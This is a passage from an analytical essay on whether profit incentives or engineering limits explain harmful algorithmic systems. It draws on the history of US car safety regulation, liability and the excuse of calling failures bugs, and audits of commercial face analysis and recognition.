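Some buyers may not care about quality at all. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) discusses software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews or simple games. Journalists who tested one such tool, Retorio, found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind a candidate raised the score a lot. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor suspect that employers tolerate this because ordinary interviews are not very good at picking workers either. The software at least saves money and offers some legal protection. They call this a hypothesis, and it is hard to test from outside. If it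 is right, publishing the software's error rates would change little, because the customers are employers, who already have what they wanted, and not the applicants.

### Targets chosen because they earn money

Supporters of the incentive view expect a company to choose a proxy target for its model that is close to its own revenue. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem in pay. In 1991 they showed that if an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers will put less effort into the rest. Similarly, a company that measures its model by sales can expect its engineers to put less effort into other aspects of the model.

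Cathy O'Neil, one of the critics in the 2019 exchange, had already argued in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that profit becomes a substitute for truth. The owners of a model see money coming in and conclude, perhaps sincerely, that it works. People the model wrongly rejects do not appear in the accounts, so nothing prompts the owners to look for the mistakes.

One of Narayanan's cases shows how a target that saves a company money can produce unequal results even when the system works as intended. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. An investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying area. Amazon said it had considered efficiency and cost. Narayanan says the details are unknown, but he suspects that segregation, income and shopping patterns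 shaped the result. A better forecast of delivery costs would not have removed the gap. He thinks the outcome was unjust, but he says scholars cannot settle how much of America's past injustice a retailer should have to remedy, which he considers a question for democratic politics.

Slee (2019), in *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI*, argues that some problems grow as algorithms become more accurate. An inaccurate algorithm has little influence because few people rely on it. Once it is accurate enough for employers, landlords or officials to rely on, the people it sorts have a reason to change the data it uses about them. They will do so if the change is within their means, if it affects the result, and if the result matters to them. Slee gives the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts child abuse and neglect. Contact with social services could raise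 a family's score, so some families felt they had to withdraw from services that might have helped them.

Slee concludes that a company running such an algorithm also needs rules, which he calls guardrails, about what people may do to influence it. Enforcing them costs money and can shrink the business. Airbnb's stated aim was to let ordinary people share their own homes, but for years nothing in its systems stopped hosts from running many listings or renting them out all year. When New York City threatened restrictions, the company expelled about a thousand hosts. Slee is not neutral, since he co-wrote a critical report on the episode. Still, the timing fits his account that the company could enforce its own rules and did so when neglecting them could cost it money. Social media feeds that promote whatever gets clicks and chatbots that flatter their users raise similar questions on a larger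 scale.

### What a rival gains

The $5m of lost revenue in the worked example may go to a competitor. Suppose two firms sell products with the same fault, and each expects to pay $4m, which is 20 per cent of the $20m harm its own product causes. If only one firm repairs its product, $5m of its revenue moves to the other. If both do, customers have no reason to switch, and each firm pays only the $2m for engineering. These figures are again invented, and the table gives one firm's gain or loss.

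| | Rival leaves the fault | Rival repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| This firm leaves the fault | −$4m | +$1m |
| This firm repairs it | −$7m | −$2m |

The firm is $3m better off leaving the fault unrepaired, whatever its rival does. The rival can make the same calculation, so both leave the fault and lose $4m each, although they would have lost only $2m each if both had repaired it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without either firm being greedier than the other, and both might welcome a law that required them both to make the repair.

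The result depends on why the repair loses revenue. If the repair would make customers use the product less whoever sold it, firms could not recover the revenue by acting together, and the repair would still cost each of them $7m. If customers prefer the repaired product, the firm that moves first gains revenue. Competition therefore obstructs repairs that buyers dislike or do not notice, but it can speed up the repair of faults that annoy them.

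An opinion article in The Conversation applies this reasoning to companies that make automated vehicles and aircraft. It blames competition for pushing Tesla, Uber and Boeing to release software too soon, and proposes that firms share life-saving algorithms and compete on comfort or customer service instead. It acknowledges that such cooperation is difficult while companies fear antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The article offers little evidence that competition, rather than poor judgement, caused the early releases. The proposal is still a sensible answer to the dilemma in the table, because no firm has a reason to hold back from adopting a safety feature that all its competitors adopt too. People make a similar argument about the race between AI laboratories.

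### Calling a failure a bug

How much of the harm a firm expects to pay for also depends on whether anyone blames it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 paper by co-author Helen Nissenbaum on why computer companies so often escape responsibility. So many people contribute to a system that it can be hard to say who caused a mistake. Users and owners blame the computer, and developers call errors bugs. Companies claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

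Cooper and colleagues argue that the word "bug" matters because programmers describe bugs as inevitable, and people seldom blame anyone for the inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since every useful model makes some errors. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. If a hospital used it on 10,000 patients, about 600 would get a wrong result, and the developer could call each one an expected error. If the accuracy later fell, the developer could call that a bug instead of admitting that it had tested the system badly. In both cases the patients bear the harm. People also decided that 94 per cent was accurate enough to release the system.

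Slee makes a related complaint about Uber. Drivers reported that ride requests appeared on their phones and vanished before they could accept them. Each vanished request could lower a driver's acceptance rate and put a bonus at risk. Uber blamed network problems and promised a fix. Slee argues that the language of software development helped the company avoid what another business would have had to treat as a breach of contract. He does not show that the network explanation was false, but even if it was true, a promise to fix the software did not repay any driver who had lost a bonus.

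What people accept as inevitable can change. Cooper and colleagues note that a bug once considered unavoidable can become negligence when testing tools improve. They also point out that researchers in their own field developed methods to correct unfair results when they could have dismissed those results as an unavoidable property of statistics. This is good evidence that engineers will take up a problem once their profession stops excusing it, though companies still have to adopt the methods.

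### What market framing leaves out

Treating a harm as a matter of product quality and customer choice can be called market framing. Under it, a fault counts as a defect only if buyers notice it and would pay to avoid it. This works reasonably well for a phone that overheats, because the person who gets burnt also chooses the next phone. It works much less well for software that monitors students by camera during exams, because the university buys the software and a student may be able to avoid it only by changing universities.

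Product quality is still a useful idea because the law already has ways to deal with products that don't work, which is why Raji and colleagues ask whether AI products do. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without showing that the seller intended to deceive anyone. But some remedies, such as warranties, mainly protect the purchaser, and compensation under a warranty is roughly limited to the value of the sale. An employer might get its money back for a useless hiring tool, but rejected applicants would get nothing. Product liability law can help people who never bought the product, but Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict.

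Narayanan makes a similar criticism of research on algorithmic fairness, a field he helped to build and has since left. Much of that research compares a model's results for different groups, which he argues overlooks the organisation using the model and therefore much of what happens to people. Employers make applicants for low-paid shop and call-centre jobs go through software assessments, but rarely use them to hire psychologists or engineers. Comparing groups within one hiring system would not reveal that difference. Bias audits were meant to protect applicants, but vendors now use them to sell these tools to employers. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let outsiders check whether its tools predict job performance.

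He is equally concerned about appeals. A person whom a system wrongly accuses of welfare fraud needs someone to hear her case, however low the average error rate is. Organisations resist hearing appeals because that requires staff, and saving on staff was a major reason for buying the software. Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly seen vendors sell a tool by promising full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print saying that a human must make the final decision. This fine print lets the vendor avoid blame, even though the customer's savings come from leaving the human out.

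Market framing also tends to leave out the question of whether anyone should build the product. In 2019, Abeba Birhane wanted developers to ask whether a tool is necessary. Narayanan cites her and other scholars for a related point, that companies adopted the criticism of biased algorithms and watered it down into vague principles they could satisfy with technical adjustments. A company is much more likely to agree to make a product fairer than to agree that it should not exist.

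*Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights, extends this argument to governments, criticising European policy documents for favouring removing bias from datasets as the best answer to discrimination by AI. Such a policy lets companies decide what counts as discrimination and when they have done enough about it. It also ignores people who neither buy the software nor have it used on them. Raji and Dobbe mention the poorly paid workers who label training data, some of it disturbing. Even a perfectly accurate model could have depended on their labour, and its customers would see no defect.

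### Preventing repair or delaying it

The incentive view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, incentives prevent repair, so a profitable fault will stay until someone changes the law or the business. In the weak version, incentives delay repair, often until a scandal or a lawsuit makes the fault expensive.

Slee comes close to the strong claim when he writes that platforms have an incentive to take ownership of their problems but not to fix them, because taking ownership keeps regulators away. He contrasts them with Wikipedia, the only non-profit among the most popular websites, which has suffered much less from people gaming the system. But he also suggests other explanations for the difference, including Wikipedia's anonymous contributors and its near absence of viral content. We can't separate the effect of profit from these other factors by looking at one website, and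 the non-profit makers of health software chose to predict cost, as commercial makers did.

The record fits the weak claim better. Narayanan names three systems that their owners changed or dropped after complaints of bias: Facebook's ad delivery, Amazon's résumé screener and a risk tool used by British police. He says companies and governments have generally been willing to act when the problem really was a discriminatory algorithm and the politics were simple, but that none of these systems would have been changed or dropped without public scrutiny and, when necessary, legal action or the threat of it. The hospital algorithm only partly fits this pattern, because its manufacturer began working on a correction before the fault became public.

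Delay can still do a lot of damage. Suppose the figures in the worked repair decision recur every year, and the firm expects to pay for 10 per cent of the harm. At the end of the third year, a newspaper exposes the fault, the firm's expected share rises to 40 per cent, and it makes the repair. Outsiders would already have suffered $60m of harm by then, though a historian might record the repair as a success for public pressure.

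Defenders of the engineering view can reply that reputation, business customers and liability also give companies incentives to repair faults. Slee himself says that platform companies made public commitments on ethics and invested in fairness research because they feared a costly backlash. But reputation depends on publicity, so a fault that its victims never discover is unlikely to damage a company's good name.

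Business customers are often better placed than the public to test what they buy, and they can take large contracts elsewhere. MD Anderson eventually gave up on Watson. Raji and colleagues accept that making a product work is a safety goal compatible with making a profit. Pressure from customers is strongest when they suffer from the fault themselves, as a hospital does when its doctors won't use a tool. It is weak when the fault saves the customer money or harms only the people on whom the customer uses the product.

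Liability protects those people more directly, because it can make a firm pay for harm to strangers. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a firm must compensate victims even if they cannot prove that it was careless. They argue that this gives whoever can best prevent the harm a reason to take great care. In the worked example, strict liability would move the firm from the first column towards the second.

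But a firm can also respond to liability by reducing its share of the damages instead of the harm. The article in The Conversation warns that companies have a perverse incentive to design AI that is "artificially innocent", so that the blame falls on someone else. In the worked example, a firm facing 40 per cent of the harm might spend $1m on lawyers and new terms of service that cut its share to 10 per cent. It would then pay $3m in all, compared with $7m for the repair, and outsiders would still suffer the full $20m of harm. Strict liability would prevent much of this, provided that customers could not sign away their rights and that courts recognised the harm. Cooper and colleagues point out that courts often do not recognise manipulation and some losses of privacy as harms.

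## What the history of car safety shows

LeCun and Gates have both cited older machines to argue that people can learn to make AI safe. Critics of technology companies cite cars to argue that an industry puts off safety until someone forces it to act. The history of car safety supports both arguments, depending on the part of the car. Most new American cars had collapsible steering columns before a federal safety standard required them, but airbags took more than forty years to get from an American patent to every new car.

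### Before anyone blamed the car

In the first half of the twentieth century, American officials blamed most road deaths on bad driving and bad roads. They built better roads, enforced traffic laws and taught people to drive. Deaths per mile fell by 80 per cent between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, according to Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader’s ‘Sack of Detroit’*, an essay critical of the safety campaigners who came later. Manufacturers had also improved cars, introducing hydraulic brakes on all four wheels, shatter-resistant windscreens and steel bodies by the 1930s, according to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). But Americans drove much more, so between 34,000 and 39,000 people still died on the roads each year in the 1950s.

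In the middle of that decade, doctors who treated people hurt in crashes began to blame the car's interior for the injuries. They described a "second collision", in which the people inside hit the dashboard, the steering wheel or, if they were thrown out, the road, a moment after the car hit something. Even when a driver's mistake caused the crash, the design of the interior strongly affected who survived. The doctors asked for padded dashboards, safety glass, stronger door latches and collapsible steering columns.

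Manufacturers had long argued that because their cars did not cause accidents, they had to make them safe only for normal driving. Courts accepted this argument, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the American government. In a 1961 speech, the president of General Motors (GM), John Gordon, called the idea of designing cars to make collisions harmless "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking" (quoted in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*, O'Shea, 2020).

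### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford had already tried to sell safety. Robert McNamara, then a senior manager there, thought the industry had a responsibility to deal with accidents and that the government might step in if it did not. Ford advertised its 1956 models with stronger door latches and a steering wheel shaped to protect the driver's chest. Buyers could pay extra for lap belts and a padded dashboard. GM's Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

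One year's sales are weak evidence for that conclusion. Chevrolet had outsold Ford in 1955 as well, and people choosing between the two also compared styling, engines and prices. Bunch and Kubacki write that it is hard to tell whether companies gained by competing on safety. The industry generally thought they had not, though some authorities disagreed.

The belief affected what manufacturers did, whether or not it was true. Bunch and Kubacki report that companies nearly always chose styling when it conflicted with safety, and that they budgeted hardly any money for safety research because they thought the subject depressed sales. Companies also seem to have felt that buyers would not pay more for safer designs. This treated safety as a matter of market demand, though buyers had little means of judging what they were being offered. A buyer in 1956 could see a car's tail fins but had no way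 to compare how well two cars would protect her in a crash.

### Four devices and their dates

The dates in the table are for cars sold in the United States.

| Device | When it was available | When it became standard | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Lap belts were an option on some cars by 1956; Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959 | Lap belts in front seats from about the 1964 models; a federal requirement from 1968 | State legislatures put pressure on manufacturers |
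| Padded interiors | Ford sold padding as an option in 1956 | Around the 1967 and 1968 models, with a federal standard from 1968 | Doctors campaigned, and the government began to demand padding in the cars it bought |
| Collapsible steering columns | Ready for production by 1966 | All 1968 cars, but some light trucks only in 1981 | Manufacturers did more than eight years of research |
| Airbags | An American patent in 1953; an option on some GM cars from the 1974 models | All cars from the 1998 models | Federal officials proposed, postponed, cancelled and revived a requirement |

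The steering column best supports the engineering view. The old column was a rigid pole attached to the front of the car, so in a frontal crash the crumpling metal pushed it back towards a driver who was already moving forwards. Engineers replaced it with tubes that slide into one another and a part that crushes at a controlled force. *History of Safety Research and Development* (1991), a paper on GM's version, traces the work to the crash-injury pioneers Hugh De Haven and John Stapp.

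GM fitted its new energy-absorbing steering column to all its 1967 cars, and several competitors had it too, as Skeels (1966) reported in *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column*. The federal standard took effect only in January 1968. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to a magazine, Toms (1970), an official of the new road-safety agency, accepted that GM and others had installed the columns before the standard applied and explained that he had not meant to deny it.

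However, the government had already put pressure on manufacturers as a buyer of cars. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration to require safety equipment in the cars it bought for federal agencies. According to Quillette, manufacturers adopted nearly all of these changes, after some complaint, in the cars they sold to the public. The federal standard for steering columns was rewritten from the purchasing rule. So although companies began the research themselves, they put the device into production when one of their largest customers was asking for it.

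Light trucks are a useful comparison because the column standard did not at first apply to them. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study published by the American road-safety agency, reports that Volkswagen apparently fitted the columns to its vans by 1970, and that GM and Jeep had fitted them to all their light trucks by 1973. Some other manufacturers waited until the standard covered such vehicles in September 1981. Part of the delay was technical, because some large vans had nearly vertical steering columns that could not easily pass the test. But by then the industry had been fitting the device to every car for over a decade.

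Manufacturers have a better record on dashboards. In the late 1960s and early 1970s they made the middle and lower parts less rigid and extended them downwards, which the federal standard did not specifically require. Kahane estimates that the redesign cut deaths among unbelted front-seat passengers in frontal crashes by 16 per cent.

### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 act

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer advising a Senate subcommittee on road safety, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He argued that manufacturers knew how to prevent many deaths and chose not to. By his figures, the industry spent 23 cents per car on safety research and about $700 per car on the annual model change, most of it for styling. In the opening chapter he attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, saying its rear suspension could make drivers lose control.

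GM hired private detectives, who questioned Nader's acquaintances about his private life. In March 1966, after this came out, the company's president apologised before the subcommittee. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The Act led to the creation of what is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can set standards for new vehicles.

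The Quillette essay argues that Nader overstated his case, and the evidence on the Corvair supports that view. NHTSA later tested the car and found that it handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries. GM had given the 1965 model a new rear suspension before Nader's book appeared, although *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, a May 2026 blog post that uses Nader's story against technology companies, says GM hired detectives instead of fixing the car.

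The essay also defends GM's spending on safety. At a 1965 hearing, Senator Robert Kennedy made GM's executives admit that the company had earned $1.7 billion the previous year and spent about $1.25 million on safety research. The $1.25 million covered only research outside the company. GM later put its total at $193 million a year, but that included testing, engineering and driver training, so it is probably too broad a measure of what GM spent on protecting people in crashes.

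Nader's main argument was that manufacturers could save lives by redesigning car interiors. It did not depend on the Corvair, and the steering column later proved him right. Quillette is more persuasive when it denies that he discovered this alone, since doctors had made the argument ten years earlier and the purchasing rules were already changing cars.

The industry accepted most of the first federal standards. Bunch and Kubacki list 46 standards issued by the late 1970s, and by their classification manufacturers considered 30 good or acceptable and only ten questionable or a nuisance. These ratings came from Arch Doty alone, who had monitored the standards for the manufacturers' association, so they may make his former employers look more accepting than they were. Still, in its written response in January 1967, Ford supported the purpose of the act and complained mainly that the deadlines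 were too short.

The first standards were easier to accept because they largely required what manufacturers already did or had agreed to do for government cars. When the agency proposed in 1970 to test steering columns at 20 miles per hour instead of 15, and to lower the permitted force on the driver's chest, every manufacturer that responded objected that no data supported the change, and the agency dropped the proposal. The manufacturers may have been right, but a regulator that relies on companies for technical knowledge will struggle to demand more than they say is possible.

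### The fight over airbags

An airbag has to detect a crash and fill within a few hundredths of a second, and nobody could build one that did this reliably when the American inventor John Hetrick patented his in 1953. By the end of the 1960s suppliers had working prototypes. In 1969 federal officials proposed requiring protection that worked without any action by the occupant, because so few people wore seat belts. Even in the late 1970s only 3 to 7 per cent of front-seat passengers did.

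Manufacturers fought the proposal for most of the next two decades. In 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the chairman and president of Ford, asked President Nixon for relief in a meeting that the White House recorded. The government postponed the requirement and turned instead to a device that prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress stopped the agency from requiring it.

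GM sold airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976, but only about 10,000 buyers chose them. It also asked the government to exempt cars with airbags from the steering-column standard, and the government granted the exemption in 1975. GM was therefore investing in airbags while the industry was resisting a requirement.

The Carter administration ordered automatic protection in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. Insurance companies, which pay for many of the injuries, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the agency had not justified the cancellation. The justices wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

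The government's next rule, in 1984, phased in automatic protection but promised to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Manufacturers then paid for a campaign in favour of belt laws. Too few states passed laws that met the conditions, so the automatic protection requirement remained, but many more people started wearing belts. Kahane estimates that the number of lives saved by vehicle safety technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mainly because people began to use belts that had been in their cars for years. Nader had opposed belt laws, telling a hearing in 1983 that they would not work.

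Chrysler began making driver's airbags standard in 1988, and in 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars by the 1998 models. Early airbags also killed people, especially children in the front seat. By 2008 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, had counted more than 290 deaths caused by airbags in low-speed crashes. Regulators let manufacturers fit less forceful airbags and later required designs that adjust to the occupant.

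Supporters of airbags had also promised too much. The agency predicted in 1977 that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,573 lives that year. Much of the difference arose because far more people wore seat belts by 2015, which left fewer lives for airbags to save. Incentives explain much of the delay, but the technology was also harder to get right than its advocates admitted.

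### Crash-test ratings

In 1979 NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, five more than the federal standard then used, and publishing the results. A manufacturer whose car did badly broke no law, but buyers could find out. The agency simplified the results into star ratings starting with the 1994 models, and the insurers' institute began its own frontal crash tests in 1995. Buyers could now compare cars on crash safety, which Ford could only assert in its 1956 advertisements.

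*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* claims that buyers mostly look at price, fuel economy and styling, and don't systematically look up crash-test ratings. Manufacturers nevertheless changed their cars to do better in the tests, and Kahane counts these voluntary changes among the improvements that saved lives. The manufacturers may have acted more from fear of bad publicity than because they expected buyers to study the scores. In a 1994 study, Kahane found that in head-on collisions between cars of equal weight, a belted driver in a car with a good score was about 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score. Better scores therefore went with better protection in real crashes, at least in those that resembled the test.

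A safety rating covers only what the testers measure. Gebru and colleagues point out that crash-test dummies became part of American safety standards in 1973, but that nearly all of them represented male bodies, and frontal crash tests did not have to include female dummies until 2011. They cite a study covering 1998 to 2008 in which belted women were 47 per cent more likely than belted men to be seriously injured in similar crashes. That doesn't prove that the dummies caused the difference, since men and women also differ in their bodies and in the cars they drive. Testing a face detector mostly on light skin leaves a similar gap.

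### How many lives the changes saved

In 1960, 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks, about 4.3 for every 100 million miles of travel. By 2012 the rate had fallen 81 per cent, to about 0.8, with 21,696 deaths that year. To find out how much of the fall was due to vehicle technology, Kahane started with the agency's record of every fatal crash since 1975 and its earlier studies of individual devices.

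The estimate for steering columns shows how those studies worked. Between 1975 and 1979, frontal crashes killed 2,119 drivers and 1,048 passengers in 1966 cars, most of which had rigid columns, and 2,573 drivers and 1,463 passengers in 1968 cars, which had the new column. The number of driver deaths per passenger death was therefore 2.02 in the older cars and 1.76 in the newer ones, a 13 per cent reduction for drivers, whom the column was meant to protect. A comparison with side and rear crashes gave 11.1 per cent, and the agency used the average of the two, 12.1 per cent.

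If a device reduces the risk of death by a fraction *e*, then *N* deaths among people who had it imply *N* ÷ (1 − *e*) deaths if they had not. Belts reduce the risk in cars by about 45 per cent, so 100 deaths among belted people imply 182 without belts, and 82 lives saved. Several devices multiply together. Kahane imagines 1,000 drivers who would have died in frontal crashes with other vehicles in cars built to 1960 standards:

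1,000 × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381

The three reductions are for the steering column, a three-point belt and an airbag, which together save 619 of the 1,000. Kahane applied this reasoning to the recorded deaths, removing the newest device from each vehicle first in his calculation. He estimates that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts, 79,989 by steering columns and 42,856 by frontal airbags.

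Kahane's total includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers fitted before a standard applied or without one, so regulation did not save all of them. He acknowledges that the total is hypothetical, because Americans might have accepted lower speed limits or stricter licensing if cars had stayed as dangerous as they were in 1960.

In his breakdown of the 81 per cent fall, better vehicles, including the greater use of belts, would alone have reduced the risk to 44 per cent of its 1960 level by 2012. All other changes, such as safer roads, better medicine, less drunk driving and an older population, would alone have reduced it to 43 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 19 per cent of the original rate.

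The two halves of the improvement, from vehicle technology and from other changes, came at different times. Vehicle technology had cut the risk by less than 10 per cent by 1975, because many old cars were still on the road. The large fall in the decade after 1965 came mostly from other changes, including new interstate highways and baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years. Vehicle technology accounted for most of the progress from 1983 to 2012. The death rate for all road users reached a low of about 1.1 per 100 million miles in 2014, rose to nearly 1.4 in 2021 and has fallen since.

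O'Shea credits Nader with helping to save millions of lives. An essay in Quillette disputes the usual figure, 3.5 million over fifty years, because it includes the effects of other measures, such as drunk-driving laws. Kahane's estimate for a similar period is less than a fifth as large. The Quillette essay also reports that road deaths fell by 41 per cent in the United States and 81 per cent in the Netherlands in the decades after 1972, and attributes the gap to an American preference for regulating cars rather than drivers. Countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove that, but the jump in lives saved after the belt laws suggests that Congress and the states lost many years by requiring cars to have seat belts without requiring people to wear them.

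### Whether safer cars made drivers careless

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attack on the 1966 act in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices. Peltzman used the years before regulation to predict how many people would have died without it, and found that the actual number was about the same. He argued that some people would have bought safer cars anyway, and that drivers who felt better protected took more risks, which endangered pedestrians.

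Kahane's figures can't show whether this objection is right, because the steering-column estimate compares drivers with passengers, or frontal crashes with other crashes. If drivers of the 1968 cars had taken more risks and had more crashes of every kind, both sides of the comparison would have risen and the ratio would have stayed the same.

Other evidence is less favourable to Peltzman. His data ended in 1972, when, by Kahane's later estimate, vehicle technology was preventing only about 5 per cent of potential occupant deaths, an effect that a statistical forecast could easily miss. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that his result depended heavily on how he set up the forecast. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied states that introduced belt laws at different times. They found that greater belt use saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA claimed, with no significant increase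 in deaths among people outside the car. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) did find that professional racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. Drivers may take slightly more risks in safer cars, but little evidence supports Peltzman's conclusion that this cancelled the safety gain.

### How far the comparison with cars holds

Padding a dashboard was easy, but developing a good steering column took years of research, and airbags were still killing children four decades after Hetrick's patent. Engineers eventually solved all of these problems, which supports the idea that persistent work can make a dangerous technology much safer. The history is much weaker evidence that companies will do this work unprompted. Carmakers did some of it voluntarily, but the most effective devices became most widely used after pressure from purchasing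 rules, state laws or federal standards.

Critics have drawn roughly this lesson for AI. Gebru and colleagues propose that every dataset should come with a document describing its origin and limits. In the first draft of their proposal, they compare AI with the early car, which Americans drove without speed limits, stop signs or driver education. They note that most motorists were reluctant to use seat belts even after the law required manufacturers to install them, and conclude that AI will probably need both regulation and public campaigns. O'Shea compares car makers who blamed drivers with technology companies that blamed users for giving away their privacy. The exam-software vendor similarly put the responsibility on users when it told students of colour to light their faces from the front.

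Software fixes can reach users much faster than improvements in car safety. Every new American car in 2012 had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, but only 20 per cent of the cars on the road had it, because people keep their cars for years. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can improve it for every user on the same day, or make it worse just as quickly. Kahane could compare 1966 cars with 1968 cars because each stayed much as it had left the factory, whereas outsiders who test a model may find that the developer has replaced it before they publish.

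Car safety also depended on counting crashes. NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash since 1975 and has used such data in 82 studies of whether particular measures worked. No agency keeps a similar record of people wrongly denied loans or ranked too low for medical care by software.

Car buyers also had a personal interest in safety, since they and their families would be inside. Crash-test ratings appeal to that interest, which is much weaker when a university buys software to monitor its students. Even car safety improvements have mostly protected the people inside. Of the 613,501 lives Kahane estimated were saved, fewer than 3,000 were those of pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. In 2005, European regulators began to require tests of how severely a car's front end injures pedestrians, but NHTSA did not propose a comparable standard until 2024.

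The comparison with car safety is weakest when a system causes harm by doing what its owner wants. Carmakers did not profit from drivers hitting the steering column, and GM could redesign the column and still sell the same car. A machine-learning model can harm people because of the target its developer chose, in which case better engineering may only help it reach that target. The Society of Actuaries rated health software much as crash tests rate cars, but it scored the tools on how accurately they predicted cost, not sickness.

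## Whether outsiders can find the failures

American regulators can test a car without asking its maker, by buying one from a dealer and crashing it. Outsiders can test some machine-learning systems almost as freely, but others run only inside a hospital or an employer's hiring department, where nobody else can try them.

### Testing commercial face analysis

In 2017 several companies sold online services that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. Anyone with an account could submit pictures and see the results. Joy Buolamwini, one of the critics in the 2019 exchange, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru used this access to test the services of IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sold Face++.

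Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) reported in *Gender Shades* that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing test collection and 86.2 per cent of another. A product could therefore score well on either while failing people with dark skin. To get more suitable photographs, they collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

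A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same photographs and added software from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of people in each group whose sex the software got wrong.

| Company and date of test | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 |
| Microsoft, August 2018 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
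| IBM, 2017 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 |
| IBM, August 2018 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 17.0 |
| Megvii, 2017 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 |
| Megvii, August 2018 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Amazon, August 2018 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 31.4 |
| Kairos, August 2018 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 22.5 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and each improved most for darker-skinned women. Amazon's software, which was not in that audit, got 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women wrong and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon could have run the published test on its own product, but by August 2018 it either had not done so or had not acted on the results.

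This is fairly good evidence that naming a company leads it to fix its product, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may also have improved, from a worse starting point. Kairos was not far behind IBM, even though the first audit had named IBM and not Kairos. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, and a company can raise its score on a familiar test without improving its product as much. Still, general progress in the technology cannot easily explain why Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell to 1.5 per cent while Amazon's was above 30.

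### Face recognition in the latest official tests

Police forces and border agencies want face recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the main public tests of the technology. Developers send in their software, and NIST staff run it on government photographs that the developers never see, which makes it hard to tune a product to the test. For its 2019 study of differences between groups, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

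The software can miss a match between two photographs of the same person, or falsely match photographs of two different people. NIST's summary page, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes many missed matches to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is training the software on too few faces from a group. Better lighting would therefore prevent few false matches, the errors behind the known wrongful arrests.

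The error rate in NIST's test of matching two good frontal photographs fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. But the differences between groups remain large. On average, the ten best systems falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, and women 4.6 times as often as men. The top system as of March 2025 made a false match in about one in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and in about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

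Ratios like the last one are unreliable because the smallest groups have the fewest photographs. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that in practice his company sees only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups. He has an interest in reporting a low figure, but NIST's photographs may also exaggerate the gap, since countries use different cameras and their officials put the wrong name on photographs at different rates.

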